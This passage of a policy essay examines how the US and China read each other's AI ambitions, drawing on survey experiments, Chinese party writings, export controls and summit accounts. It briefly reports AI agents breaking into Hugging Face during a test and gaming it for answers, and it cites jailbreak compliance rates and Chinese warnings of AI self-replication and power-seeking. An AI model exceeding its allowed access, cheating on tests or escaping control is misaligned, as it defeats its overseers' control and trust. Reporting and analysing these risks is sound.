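Citizens do not decide whether to blockade an island or restrict the sale of chips, so these findings matter for policy only if officials think in similar ways. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and the public. He concluded that political scientists overstate the gap between the two groups. Much of the difference in their attitudes comes from the elites' demographic makeup, not from special knowledge.

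*Replication data for public and expert preferences in survey experiments* (2025) accompanies a study that gave identical experiments to American citizens and State Department employees. The diplomats objected more strongly to military action against other democracies and had stronger preferences about war and peace in general. A vignette given to the public may therefore predict the direction of an official's reaction but not its strength.

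Professional experience does little to keep people from misreading others. Kertzer and four colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public from 2004 to 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was, mostly because they relied on a stereotype. Since they misjudged their fellow citizens, whom pollsters question every week, it would be surprising if they were reliably right about the Politburo.

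Officials also work in groups, and Kertzer and his colleagues found in three large experiments that groups were about as prone as individuals to the biases that favour hawkish choices. In a 2025 study, groups began with higher estimates of a rival's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less in response to new information. A committee's first impression may therefore matter more than any signal the rival sends afterwards. Haste probably strengthens hawkish biases. Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer found, partly by putting people under time pressure, that quick judgments favour retaliation and the deterrence model, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy.

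These studies are better evidence about Washington than about Beijing. Researchers have questioned Israeli legislators and American diplomats, but not the small group around Xi. Chinese citizens may also give cautious answers to questions about their own government. The scenarios in these experiments involved territorial disputes, trade and military threats, not AI. Respondents who can picture warships near Hawaii may have no settled view of what it would mean for a rival to have the best AI model, so the findings may not apply well to a race for AGI.

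### How China reads the United States

Chinese opinion polls also show the harsh view of American motives found in the 2016 data. In a 2024 survey by the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, 87.5% of Chinese respondents said the American goal was to "contain China's development". Scobell and He, who cite the survey, add that almost half thought the United States was trying to subvert China's political system through "peaceful evolution", the party's term for undermining communist rule without war. Still, about 80% had a neutral or positive view of American citizens.

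Scobell and He do not give the survey's sample, so readers cannot tell whether the results are precise enough to justify a decimal place. Tsinghua is a state university, and respondents had spent years reading that Washington wants to contain China, so some may have given the expected answer. Their warmer view of American citizens is a small sign that they did not just pick the most hostile option each time, although the party itself often distinguishes between the American people and their government.

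The belief is also partly true. American restrictions on advanced chips are meant to hold back Chinese AI, and Amodei openly wants to preserve the American lead. American officials have usually denied that they aim to hold back China's development as a whole. Chinese respondents who see the chip rules as containment are largely right about the rules, and go beyond the evidence only if they treat them as proof of that broader aim.

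Chinese opinion about other places is less uniformly suspicious. *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports on two surveys by the Carter Center and Emory University, of 1,428 people in the summer of 2025 and 2,506 that winter. Taiwan was the most favoured of China's neighbours, ahead of Russia and Singapore. This is weak evidence about the risk of war, because people who regard the Taiwanese as compatriots can like them and still expect unification.

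Scobell and He criticise an error in Washington that they also see among Chinese leaders. In their view, Beijing infers American intentions from American capabilities, namely US armed forces, alliances and cultural influence. Wang Jisi has told American readers that Chinese elites think Washington has more tools to influence China than it had against the Soviet Union.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 articles from China's largest academic database, published between 1988 and 2022, whose titles contain the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military". The writers were mostly officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, which was named more often than all other countries combined.

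Interest in the subject was minimal until 2015. In late 2014 the Pentagon had announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to stay ahead of rivals with new technology such as AI. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Se-dol at the board game Go. Chinese strategists immediately saw military uses for it. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University wrote that in this field "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". Most of the articles called for urgent action. A few were wary, and two writers warned that adopting AI hastily could bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

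The study finds anxiety and a good deal of admiration in these articles, which mostly discuss catching up with the United States, not overtaking it. This is some evidence against the idea that Chinese planners began their work on military AI with a plan for dominance. But the articles are public and do not state the PLA's official position. They also stop in 2022, when China was further behind and its writers would naturally have discussed catching up, whatever the country planned to do afterwards.

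State media applied the same suspicion to the American debate of September 2026 about slowing AI down. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides wanted to contain China. Amodei was on one side, and on the other was Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, who opposed a moratorium because he thought it would cost the United States its edge over China. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running". Two days earlier, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) had quoted Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who worried that containing China was crowding out attention to safety and long-term risk.

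The Global Times chooses which experts to quote, so its articles are much better evidence of the line the party wants to promote than of what the party's leaders believe. The articles have a point about Amodei and Johnson, who both tied their positions to the American lead. They leave out other Americans, such as Lifland, who want to pause and then negotiate with Beijing. Ma's argument also can't be refuted. Ma assumes that a company that keeps going wants to beat China, and that a company that proposes to slow down wants to trick China into slowing down. On those assumptions, no American conduct could count as evidence of good faith. Team B reasoned the same way about Soviet submarine detection.

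### How alike the two readings are

In 1961 the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke some Russian and had visited the Soviet Union, wrote that the Russians' distorted picture of America was curiously like the American picture of them, and called it a mirror image. Abbe, like Scobell and He, thinks the United States and China similarly infer hostile aims from each other's strength while considering their own strength defensive.

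The experiments strongly support the claim that each side sees itself as defensive. There is less direct support for the claim that each side infers the other's aims from its military strength. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek asked about motives in a confrontation, and did not test whether people infer aims from the size of an arsenal. The evidence for that comes from Yarhi-Milo's work on American intelligence agencies and Scobell and He's interpretation of both governments. Chinese strategists were often reacting to the Pentagon's public announcement that it wanted to widen the gap, rather than to American strength alone.

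The two readings also differ. Chinese respondents were more suspicious than American ones in 2016. In the AI literature, American writers worry about losing a lead and Chinese writers about never closing a gap. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute whom Qi quotes, offers another explanation for American fears, that Americans expect other countries to do to them what they would do to others. An experiment by Daniel Ames and colleagues in 2012 suggests nearly the reverse, that Americans who project their own views onto China fear it less. American participants wanted to reduce military activity in the South China Sea but generally thought Chinese citizens would prefer to escalate. Those who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume that the Chinese shared their preferences, while those who felt different were more likely to see them as competitive and eager to dominate.

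Fear on each side has shaped AI policy on the other. In 2016 the White House published two reports on AI, which many Chinese strategists took as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. The following year China's State Council issued its own plan, which some analysts found strikingly similar to the American one. China had AI programmes before 2016, so the American reports did not create its ambition. American commentators then described the Chinese plan as a geopolitical master plan, and many called for a "whole-of-nation" effort in response.

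## What China says and does about advanced AI

Some Americans took China's 2017 AI plan for a geopolitical master plan, and it is often the starting point for the claim that China is racing for AGI or superintelligence. In November 2024 Jacob Helberg, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission had just urged Congress to fund an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

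In the claim that China is racing to build AGI, "China" could mean the party leadership, the companies that build the models, or the scientists who advise both, and these groups don't all want the same thing. "Racing" is also a stronger word than "wanting", because it implies giving up other goals to reach AGI before the Americans do. A government that only wanted better factories would also subsidise chips, train engineers and talk of leading the world, so these actions are not much evidence of a race. How the government uses advanced chips, its scarcest resource, is more informative.

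### What the party and state plan for

The State Council's 2017 plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its numerical targets were for the size of the industry, with a core AI sector worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030. The plan did not define success as building AI that matches human abilities.

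Xi has led two Politburo study sessions on AI, in 2018 and in April 2025. At the second, he told the Politburo to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software and to keep AI oriented towards practical use. He also warned of unprecedented risks. Yu Xiaohui (2026), who runs a state research institute, wrote in the Qiushi article *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately Grasping the AI Frontier and the Competitive Landscape") that Xi regards faster AI development as a strategic question for the country.

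Four months later the State Council published its AI Plus programme, which aims to spread AI through the economy. It calls for the penetration of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials can meet both targets with existing models.

There is some evidence that China's leaders want AGI, but it is ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The term can also mean "general-purpose AI", a fair description of ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier. When the city of Beijing published measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng* that May, it mostly offered companies computing power, data and customers. The phrase is therefore better evidence that the leadership had noticed large language models than that it wanted what OpenAI means by AGI.

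Party writers sometimes reject the idea of AI as a separate "mind". Yang Jianlei (2026) argues in the party journal Red Flag Manuscript that people instead want a tool that extends human abilities. His article, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The Stronger AI Gets, What Do We Need More Of?"), lists China's advantages as stable and plentiful electricity, a complete range of industries, millions of factories in which to try things out, and a state that can coordinate them. He admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips. In *Shooting the Suns*, the France-based scholar Nicholas Bequelin (2026) places this thinking in a longer history, in which China's leaders have treated science as a means of development and state-building since well before AI.

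These texts are consistent with a government that wants AI to make the country richer and stronger. They don't rule out a race, because the goal of "leading the world in AI by 2030" requires more as AI improves. If the best systems in 2030 are AGI, a government that insists on having the best systems is aiming at AGI, whether or not it planned to in 2017. The plan would then lead to a race without anyone in Beijing deciding to start one.

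### Where the money and chips go

Public spending on AI is large and spread widely. In January 2025 the government set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. The third round of its chip fund raised 344 billion yuan in May 2024, nearly six times as much. Bank of America analysts estimated in June 2025 that all Chinese investment in AI that year would total at most $98 billion, with more than half from the government. The government's share would equal about 0.3% of China's economy, not counting the PLA's own purchases. Amazon alone planned to invest about $100 billion in 2025, mostly in AI.

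The chip fund would make sense whether or not China was racing to build AGI, but smaller programmes are better evidence of its intentions. Several Chinese cities give small companies vouchers that pay part of their computing bills, which spreads scarce computing power across many users. A government racing to build AGI would more likely concentrate it in one or two laboratories.

In September 2025, China's internet regulator also told the largest technology companies to stop buying an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. Beijing wanted them to buy from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The chip was weak, so China gave up little, and the order may have been partly a move in the trade dispute. Even so, the order fits a government that puts self-reliance above speed, at least when it loses little speed by doing so.

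### What the companies want and what they can reach

Chinese companies are much more open about AGI than the state is. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal and that chip bans, not money, were its main problem. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told a conference that AGI was certain to come and was only the beginning, and that the final goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself.

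By late 2026 Chinese laboratories were talking about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors. Jacques Thibodeau (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Wu's speech is an exception, but it is only one speech by an executive who sells cloud computing, and it may have been meant to attract customers as much as to express beliefs.

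American executives also have things to sell when they predict superintelligence, so it would be unfair to believe them and dismiss Wu. Many of these statements are probably sincere. DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu was not obviously promoting a product when he wrote that he had to join the arms race. If "China is racing for AGI" means that several Chinese companies are trying to build it as fast as they can, the claim is largely true.

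Researchers at the forecasting group Epoch AI estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Parrack's more recent figure shows a wider gap, at nine to one. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years. Lin complained that Chinese laboratories used most of their computing power just to serve customers, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

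The gap in quality is much smaller, only a few months by Parrack's estimate. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says that American chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but that Chinese rivals are finding workarounds to narrow the gap. It also says that Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at cyberattacks, prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions.

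A gap of a few months is poor evidence of a company's aims. A company racing as hard as it can with a ninth of the chips could be a few months behind, but so could one content to follow, because copying a method is easier than discovering it. The gap does matter for what the companies could do next. A laboratory a few months behind might take the lead quickly if its rival stopped or if AI began to speed up its own development. Zhipu's plan for a self-training model therefore deserves more attention than Wu's vision of the distant future.

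### What the scientists say

Chinese scientists disagree with one another about AGI at least as much as American ones do. Zhu Songchun returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to lead the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a research centre with government support. In 2023 he urged the state to treat AGI as it had treated the "two bombs, one satellite" programme, which gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. Zhu comes closer than anyone else in China to advocating a Manhattan Project for AI. He also doubts that large language models will lead to AGI, so the project he wants would differ from the American companies' work. His institute shows that the state pays for some AGI research under that name, but his 2023 appeal suggests that the state had not adopted his plan.

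Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues nearly the opposite. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with a People's Daily commentator, he said that safety should come first. The newspaper's introduction cited a foreign open letter calling for a temporary ban on superintelligence. The Chinese original, Peng Fei and Zeng Yi (2026), *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence"), appeared in the People's Daily in January. That July, Zeng told a forum in Beijing that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and driving them extinct, as Guancha reported in *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches at Tsinghua, co-wrote a 2024 paper in Science with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that asked governments to prepare for extreme risks.

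Others think the subject is overblown. When Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", the scholar Jiang Yuhao replied in a Chinese policy journal that renaming the technology would not make it more productive. According to ChinaTechNews's *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jiang thinks today's models can do only repetitive work that people can spell out as rules.

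None of these people sets policy. But the People's Daily chooses its long interviews deliberately, and it published one in which Zeng warned about superintelligence ten months before the party's theory journal took up the subject.

### Keeping Chinese AI at home

Chinese companies have for years published their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download and run them. A government trying to win a race for AGI would have a strong reason to stop them from giving away their best models. Openness has helped the companies win users abroad, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes it as part of how Beijing courts other countries.

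In the summer of 2026 Chinese officials began to reconsider overseas access to the country's top AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that the authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export limits, which could have covered unreleased models, and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The report relied on unnamed sources, and for three months it was the only evidence that officials were reconsidering.

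On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls that were much milder than the July talks had suggested. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to install a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad, but not to serve foreigners over the internet. Companies that publish open models would get a simplified licence. The controls would not apply to technology that is already public. The ministry took comments until 15 November, but told exporters to start registering certain transfers immediately.

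DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of the best-known Chinese AI companies, were among the first to go through the new process. ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to state television announced that they had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. The commerce ministry gave misuse as one reason for the controls, citing AI that can write and alter malicious software by itself.

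So Beijing now wants to be able to hold a model back, which it could not easily do before, but it has so far chosen not to. If the state were racing for a decisive lead, it would probably have held back more. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the leadership is racing for AGI. The analyst also thinks there is a 30% chance that a racing leadership would have let top laboratories keep publishing their models, and an 80% chance that one that was not racing would have. The likelihood ratio is 0.375, so the analyst's estimate that the leadership is racing falls from 30% to about 14%. An objector could fairly reply that a country that is behind loses little by publishing, so even a racing leadership might allow it 60% of the time. The estimate would then fall only to about 24%.

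### Fear of losing control

Chinese officials have written about losing control of AI since at least September 2024, when a safety framework drawn up under the internet regulator included the possibility. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), also from Reuters, reports that the framework said a future AI that obtained resources, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power could not be ruled out. The expanded version of September 2025 added that this might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website mentioned risks to human survival.

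In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies followed with guidelines for AI agents. The guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and they leave users the final say over an agent's decisions. These duties would burden developers only slightly, since companies would want their agents to behave properly anyway. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside its AI companies, as Amodei has for American ones, although its standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments.

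The party has worried mostly about people using AI against it. The 2025 framework also covers disinformation that could threaten social stability (Jamestown, 2025). In an April 2026 Qiushi article, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed the great-power contest over technology among six threats to China, and pointed to the use of AI to choose targets in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel (Trivium China, 2026). In September he published an essay on AI that named six main risks. One was to the security of the political regime, according to Rao (2026) in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Thorbecke (2026) points out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that human extinction was not among them. Chen's chief concern was deepfakes and influence operations that could damage social stability.

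Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's pursuit of AI cannot be separated from the need to preserve the party's control. If that is right, the party has a selfish reason to avoid an AI that nobody can control, which makes its talk of human control more believable than its talk of benefiting humanity. It has an equally selfish reason to want a very capable AI that obeys it.

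The party press has become blunter over 2026. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Qiushi's website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?"), a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026). Zhong compared the agents to a student who climbs out of the exam hall to search the teacher's desk for the answers. He explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the planet into paper clips, and concluded that loss of control is a "real" risk. He blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market, and insisted that the answer was better governance, not a refusal to develop AI.

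On 16 November 2026, Qiushi warned of an "intelligence explosion" and of AI that might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Thibodeau quotes Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, is looser than the English one, and some Chinese readers take it to mean only a burst of intelligence.

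How much the article reveals depends on whose view it was. Qiushi's editors would be unlikely to print such a warning against the leadership's wishes. But the article may be a faction's bid for influence, as the "layered publicity" model allows, and some readers think it gives only the journal's own view. It did not call for slowing down. Two weeks later the People's Daily ran *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed Up Building a Safe and Controllable AI Development System"), a long article by Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads a provincial academy of social sciences. Zhang listed loss of control among many other risks and did not mention an intelligence explosion. One provincial scholar's omission is only weak evidence that the phrase had not become the party line, but party-line phrases normally start appearing in articles like his.

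A government can fear AI and still race to build it. Amodei fears it, and Anthropic builds some of the most capable models in the world. In a July speech in Shanghai, Xi said AI should run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on Qiushi's website, adds that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is recklessness. An official could quote that sentence to justify either delaying a risky model or releasing it. The real test of China's priorities would be whether a regulator held up an important model because it might escape control, even though the delay would help an American rival.

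### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September, while Trump resisted curbs. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) describes the Chinese account of those talks, in which Xi proposed that the two countries continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. Officials then set up a formal dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI.

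They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two governments described the meeting differently.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave it | Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, speaking to reporters | Foreign ministry's written record |
| General commitment | "Joint guardrails", with no details | AI should stay "always under human control" |
| Military AI | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | No such agreement |

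Bessent gave the military part of the American account in a television interview after he returned, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's written record of the meeting is short and, as Thibodeau notes, adds little detail. Neither side had explained how the agreement would work, Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Its scope is also unclear, since requiring a person to approve every use of AI in war would rule out many weapons that both armies are developing, but requiring only that a person be "involved" somewhere might rule out almost nothing.

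Perhaps Xi agreed to more than his ministry wanted to publish, or Bessent heard a commitment in a polite general remark. Governments have an interest in describing summits as successes, and Trump had mocked AI risk not long before, so an agreement was useful to him. The Chinese phrase is easier to interpret, because Xi had used it in July and it committed him to nothing new. Both accounts are weak evidence of intentions, since either government could have given its account without being sincere. In 2024 the two governments agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and outsiders cannot verify that either.

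The incident channel could be more informative than any of these statements. If Beijing used it to tell its chief rival that a Chinese model had escaped, the report would be a credible signal because it would embarrass Beijing and might help the rival.

### Four ways to read the record

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge is the best-known sceptic about the race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that Americans have largely created the story of a race to superintelligence, and that there is little sign the Chinese government is pursuing it. He thinks the story is dangerous because it could come true. If American leaders race because they believe China is racing, Chinese leaders may conclude that they have to race too. In 2018 he and Stephen Cave warned that talk of a race could do harm even if no race existed. American companies have since used such talk to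 lobby against regulation.

The evidence up to 2025 supports him about the state, but less so about the companies, since Liang and Wu stated their goals openly. His argument also has to account for how quickly a government can change its mind, as the United States did after 1940, when it had no serious atomic bomb project.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives a compatible account, in which a shortage of chips and Beijing's priorities push Chinese developers to compete in other ways, such as through lower prices, open models and use in industry. This explains the companies' behaviour better than the idea that they are simply losing a single race to AGI, but it leaves open whether they would return to that race if they had the resources.

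That possibility is the basis of a more suspicious reading, in which China, short of chips, pursues the same goal as the Americans by spreading AI through its economy. Yang's article in Red Flag Manuscript comes close to this view. He hopes that foreign restrictions will free China from copying the West's "brute-force" reliance on computing power and electricity. Demand from Chinese factories would improve the country's models and chips, and China would move from following to leading. But Yang wants to lead in useful AI and denies that AI should become a mind of its own, so he can't be described as a secret believer in superintelligence.

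The remaining possibility is that policy changed during 2026. Within about five months, Mythos alarmed Beijing, officials talked to companies about keeping their best models at home, the ministries drafted export controls, and Qiushi discussed the intelligence explosion. These events may have a single cause, the sudden improvement in American models, in which case they are one piece of evidence rather than four. They also suggest that the government has begun to take very advanced AI seriously, which it would need to do before either racing to build it or negotiating about it.

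The readings predict different things if China's shortage of chips eases, through better Chinese chips or looser American rules.

| Reading | Where extra chips would go | Open release of the best models |
|---|---|---|
| The state is not racing for superintelligence | Mostly to running AI for companies and the public | Continues |
| Several races at once | To whichever market pays, including some large training runs | Continues while it wins users |
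| Diffusion is a detour to the same goal | The state steers them to a few laboratories for the largest training runs | Stops once a Chinese model nears the lead |
| Policy shifted in 2026 | As in the detour, but only after mid-2026 | Regulators start refusing licences |

Chinese laboratories would probably train bigger models with extra chips whichever reading is right, so a single large training run would be weak evidence for either. If the state took computing power away from businesses and gave it to one or two laboratories, that would be much stronger evidence, because AI Plus depends on those businesses. The companies that lost their chips would probably notice. No such move was publicly known by the beginning of December 2026.

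## How readings of China are used in arguments about export controls and the pace of AI

China is short of advanced chips partly because the United States has restricted their sale since October 2022. Supporters of these export controls want Washington to tighten them, and many also think that American companies can slow AI development only as far as their lead over China allows. Most versions of these two positions depend much more on the nature of China's government and on what AI can do than on China's ambitions.

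### Anthropic's two scenarios

*2028* (May 2026), a policy paper by the AI company Anthropic, makes one of the fullest recent cases for tighter export controls. It describes two futures. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Washington has not acted and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Beijing has used them in its economy and armed forces more effectively than the United States has used its own, and the balance of power has moved towards China.

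Anthropic fears this outcome partly because AI could do much of the repressive work of watching and punishing people, for which authoritarian governments have always needed other people. In Xinjiang, in western China, security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to control ethnic minorities. Anthropic also expects AI to change the military balance. It reports that the PLA has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and thinks a government could field a new capability "in weeks, not years". Finally, it argues that a close race would make companies careless about safety. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. An American government test found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique,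 compared with 8% for American models.

This argument depends on claim 3, that China would use a lead to coerce others, and claim 4, that tighter controls would reduce the danger. It barely uses claim 1, that China seeks dominance beyond its present claims. The paper mentions Taiwan only as one of the democracies whose companies make chips. The argument relies only slightly more on claim 2, that China is racing for AGI or superintelligence. Anthropic calls the CCP "highly motivated" to lead in AI but objects to the word "race" because it implies a finish line.

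Some of the evidence for claim 3 is weaker than the rest. Xinjiang shows how the party treats people it already rules, and most large armies want AI, not only China's. Chinese hacking is better evidence because its victims include governments and companies in countries whose land China does not claim. It suggests that Beijing would use stronger AI to spy abroad and perhaps to sabotage, which is serious but well short of military domination. All the paper's examples are consistent with the irredentist reading.

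Amodei came closer to a claim about Chinese intentions in January 2025, when he wrote that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could probably direct "more talent, capital, and focus" to military uses. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who quotes the passage in his newsletter ChinAI, doubts that China could do this so easily. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and Ding has found that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology between civilian and military users. He also questions whether a Chinese laboratory with a model like Mythos would have to give the government first access, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws are vague about who must report. He grants that Anthropic's worry has some validity.

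Ding is more convincing about drones than about hacking. Armies take years to adjust to drones, which need factories, training and new tactics. A model that finds software flaws needs only a computer and someone willing to use it, so "weeks" is a plausible estimate for hacking.

### How much slowing a lead allows

Amodei gave an early version of his limit on slowing down in the ChinaTalk interview. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. He wanted the lead because he did not think authoritarian countries would use powerful AI well, and because without a lead everyone would feel pressure to race. That pressure would exist even if China's leaders meant no harm.

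Export controls provide the lead over China that a slowdown would use up. In a passage of his September essay quoted by Global Times, Amodei expected his proposed measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The measures include limits on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic had argued in July that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation.

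That argument creates a problem for the ceiling, because if Chinese companies stay close by copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. Suppose the American lead, and so the ceiling, is six months. If each month of American delay cost Chinese companies half a month, the lead would shrink by half a month per month of delay, and American companies could slow by 12 months. If distillation matters little, the ceiling stays at six months, but a crackdown on distillation would hardly widen the lead. Ding considers Anthropic's assumption that Chinese companies depend on distillation unfounded. A blog post called *America First* proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models, but calls the idea speculative for now.

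Parrack thinks the American lead should not be measured in months. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if the two were equally capable. It could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety and still keep up with China using a fraction of its chips. Parrack adds that this depends on nobody stealing the models, since a theft could erase most of the lead overnight.

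Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a full stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is again an argument from the type of government. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much more capable model help build its successors. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. With a lead of a few months, the proposal is near the limit of what Amodei's own rule allows if China does not slow down as well.

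Amodei seems less worried about the limit than he was in September. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei now answers the China objection by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland, by contrast, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than any lead could cover, and that the United States therefore probably needs an agreement with China.

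### What a lead would consist of

All these calculations treat the lead as one number. Bauschard, who doubts that there is a single lead, argues that an advantage matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. His example is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways the Americans could neither detect nor repair. A lead of a few points on a benchmark would not have that effect, because a country still has to find the minerals, build the drones and organise the units that fly them.

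In "The Myth of the AI Race", a *Foreign Affairs* article of January 2026, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden and now a professor at Stanford, says he expects neither the United States nor China to achieve lasting dominance in AI. When he was interviewed for the Carnegie Endowment, his host described a dilemma in which business leaders warn that regulation will lose the race, while others warn that an AI free-for-all would damage America itself. If Kahl is right, a country could recover from falling behind for a time, and the business leaders' warning is much weaker. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, likewise argues that people who think pacing would let China win misread Beijing's capabilities.

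The opposing view is that a lead in AI would become a lead in everything else. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would automate labour as well as research. Robot factories would then build more robot factories, and the leading country could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. If he is right, the other strengths Bauschard lists would stop mattering, because AI would supply them. Nobody has yet seen growth of that kind, but AI already does a growing share of AI research, so the possibility is not purely hypothetical.

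Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that the same systems will obey the Chinese government. This is a little unfair to the September essay, which first discusses Chinese projects that lose control of their AI and then those that keep it. The objection works better against people who treat an American lead as enough for safety, because a lead would not protect anyone if nobody could control the systems.

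In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away from the United States on AI, according to ChinaTechNews's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). If falling behind were an unlimited loss, no evidence about Beijing's intentions could make holding back the better choice. The same reasoning would justify stopping AI altogether, because losing control of it could also be an unlimited loss.

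### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Many critics accept that China is a rival but argue that export controls help China. They say that Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips will buy Chinese ones, and that their money and experience will help improve those chips. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, called the controls a failure in 2025. A Chinese AI engineer, in a reply to Amodei translated in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, argues more mildly that controls may shift the pace of competition but will not stop AI from spreading.

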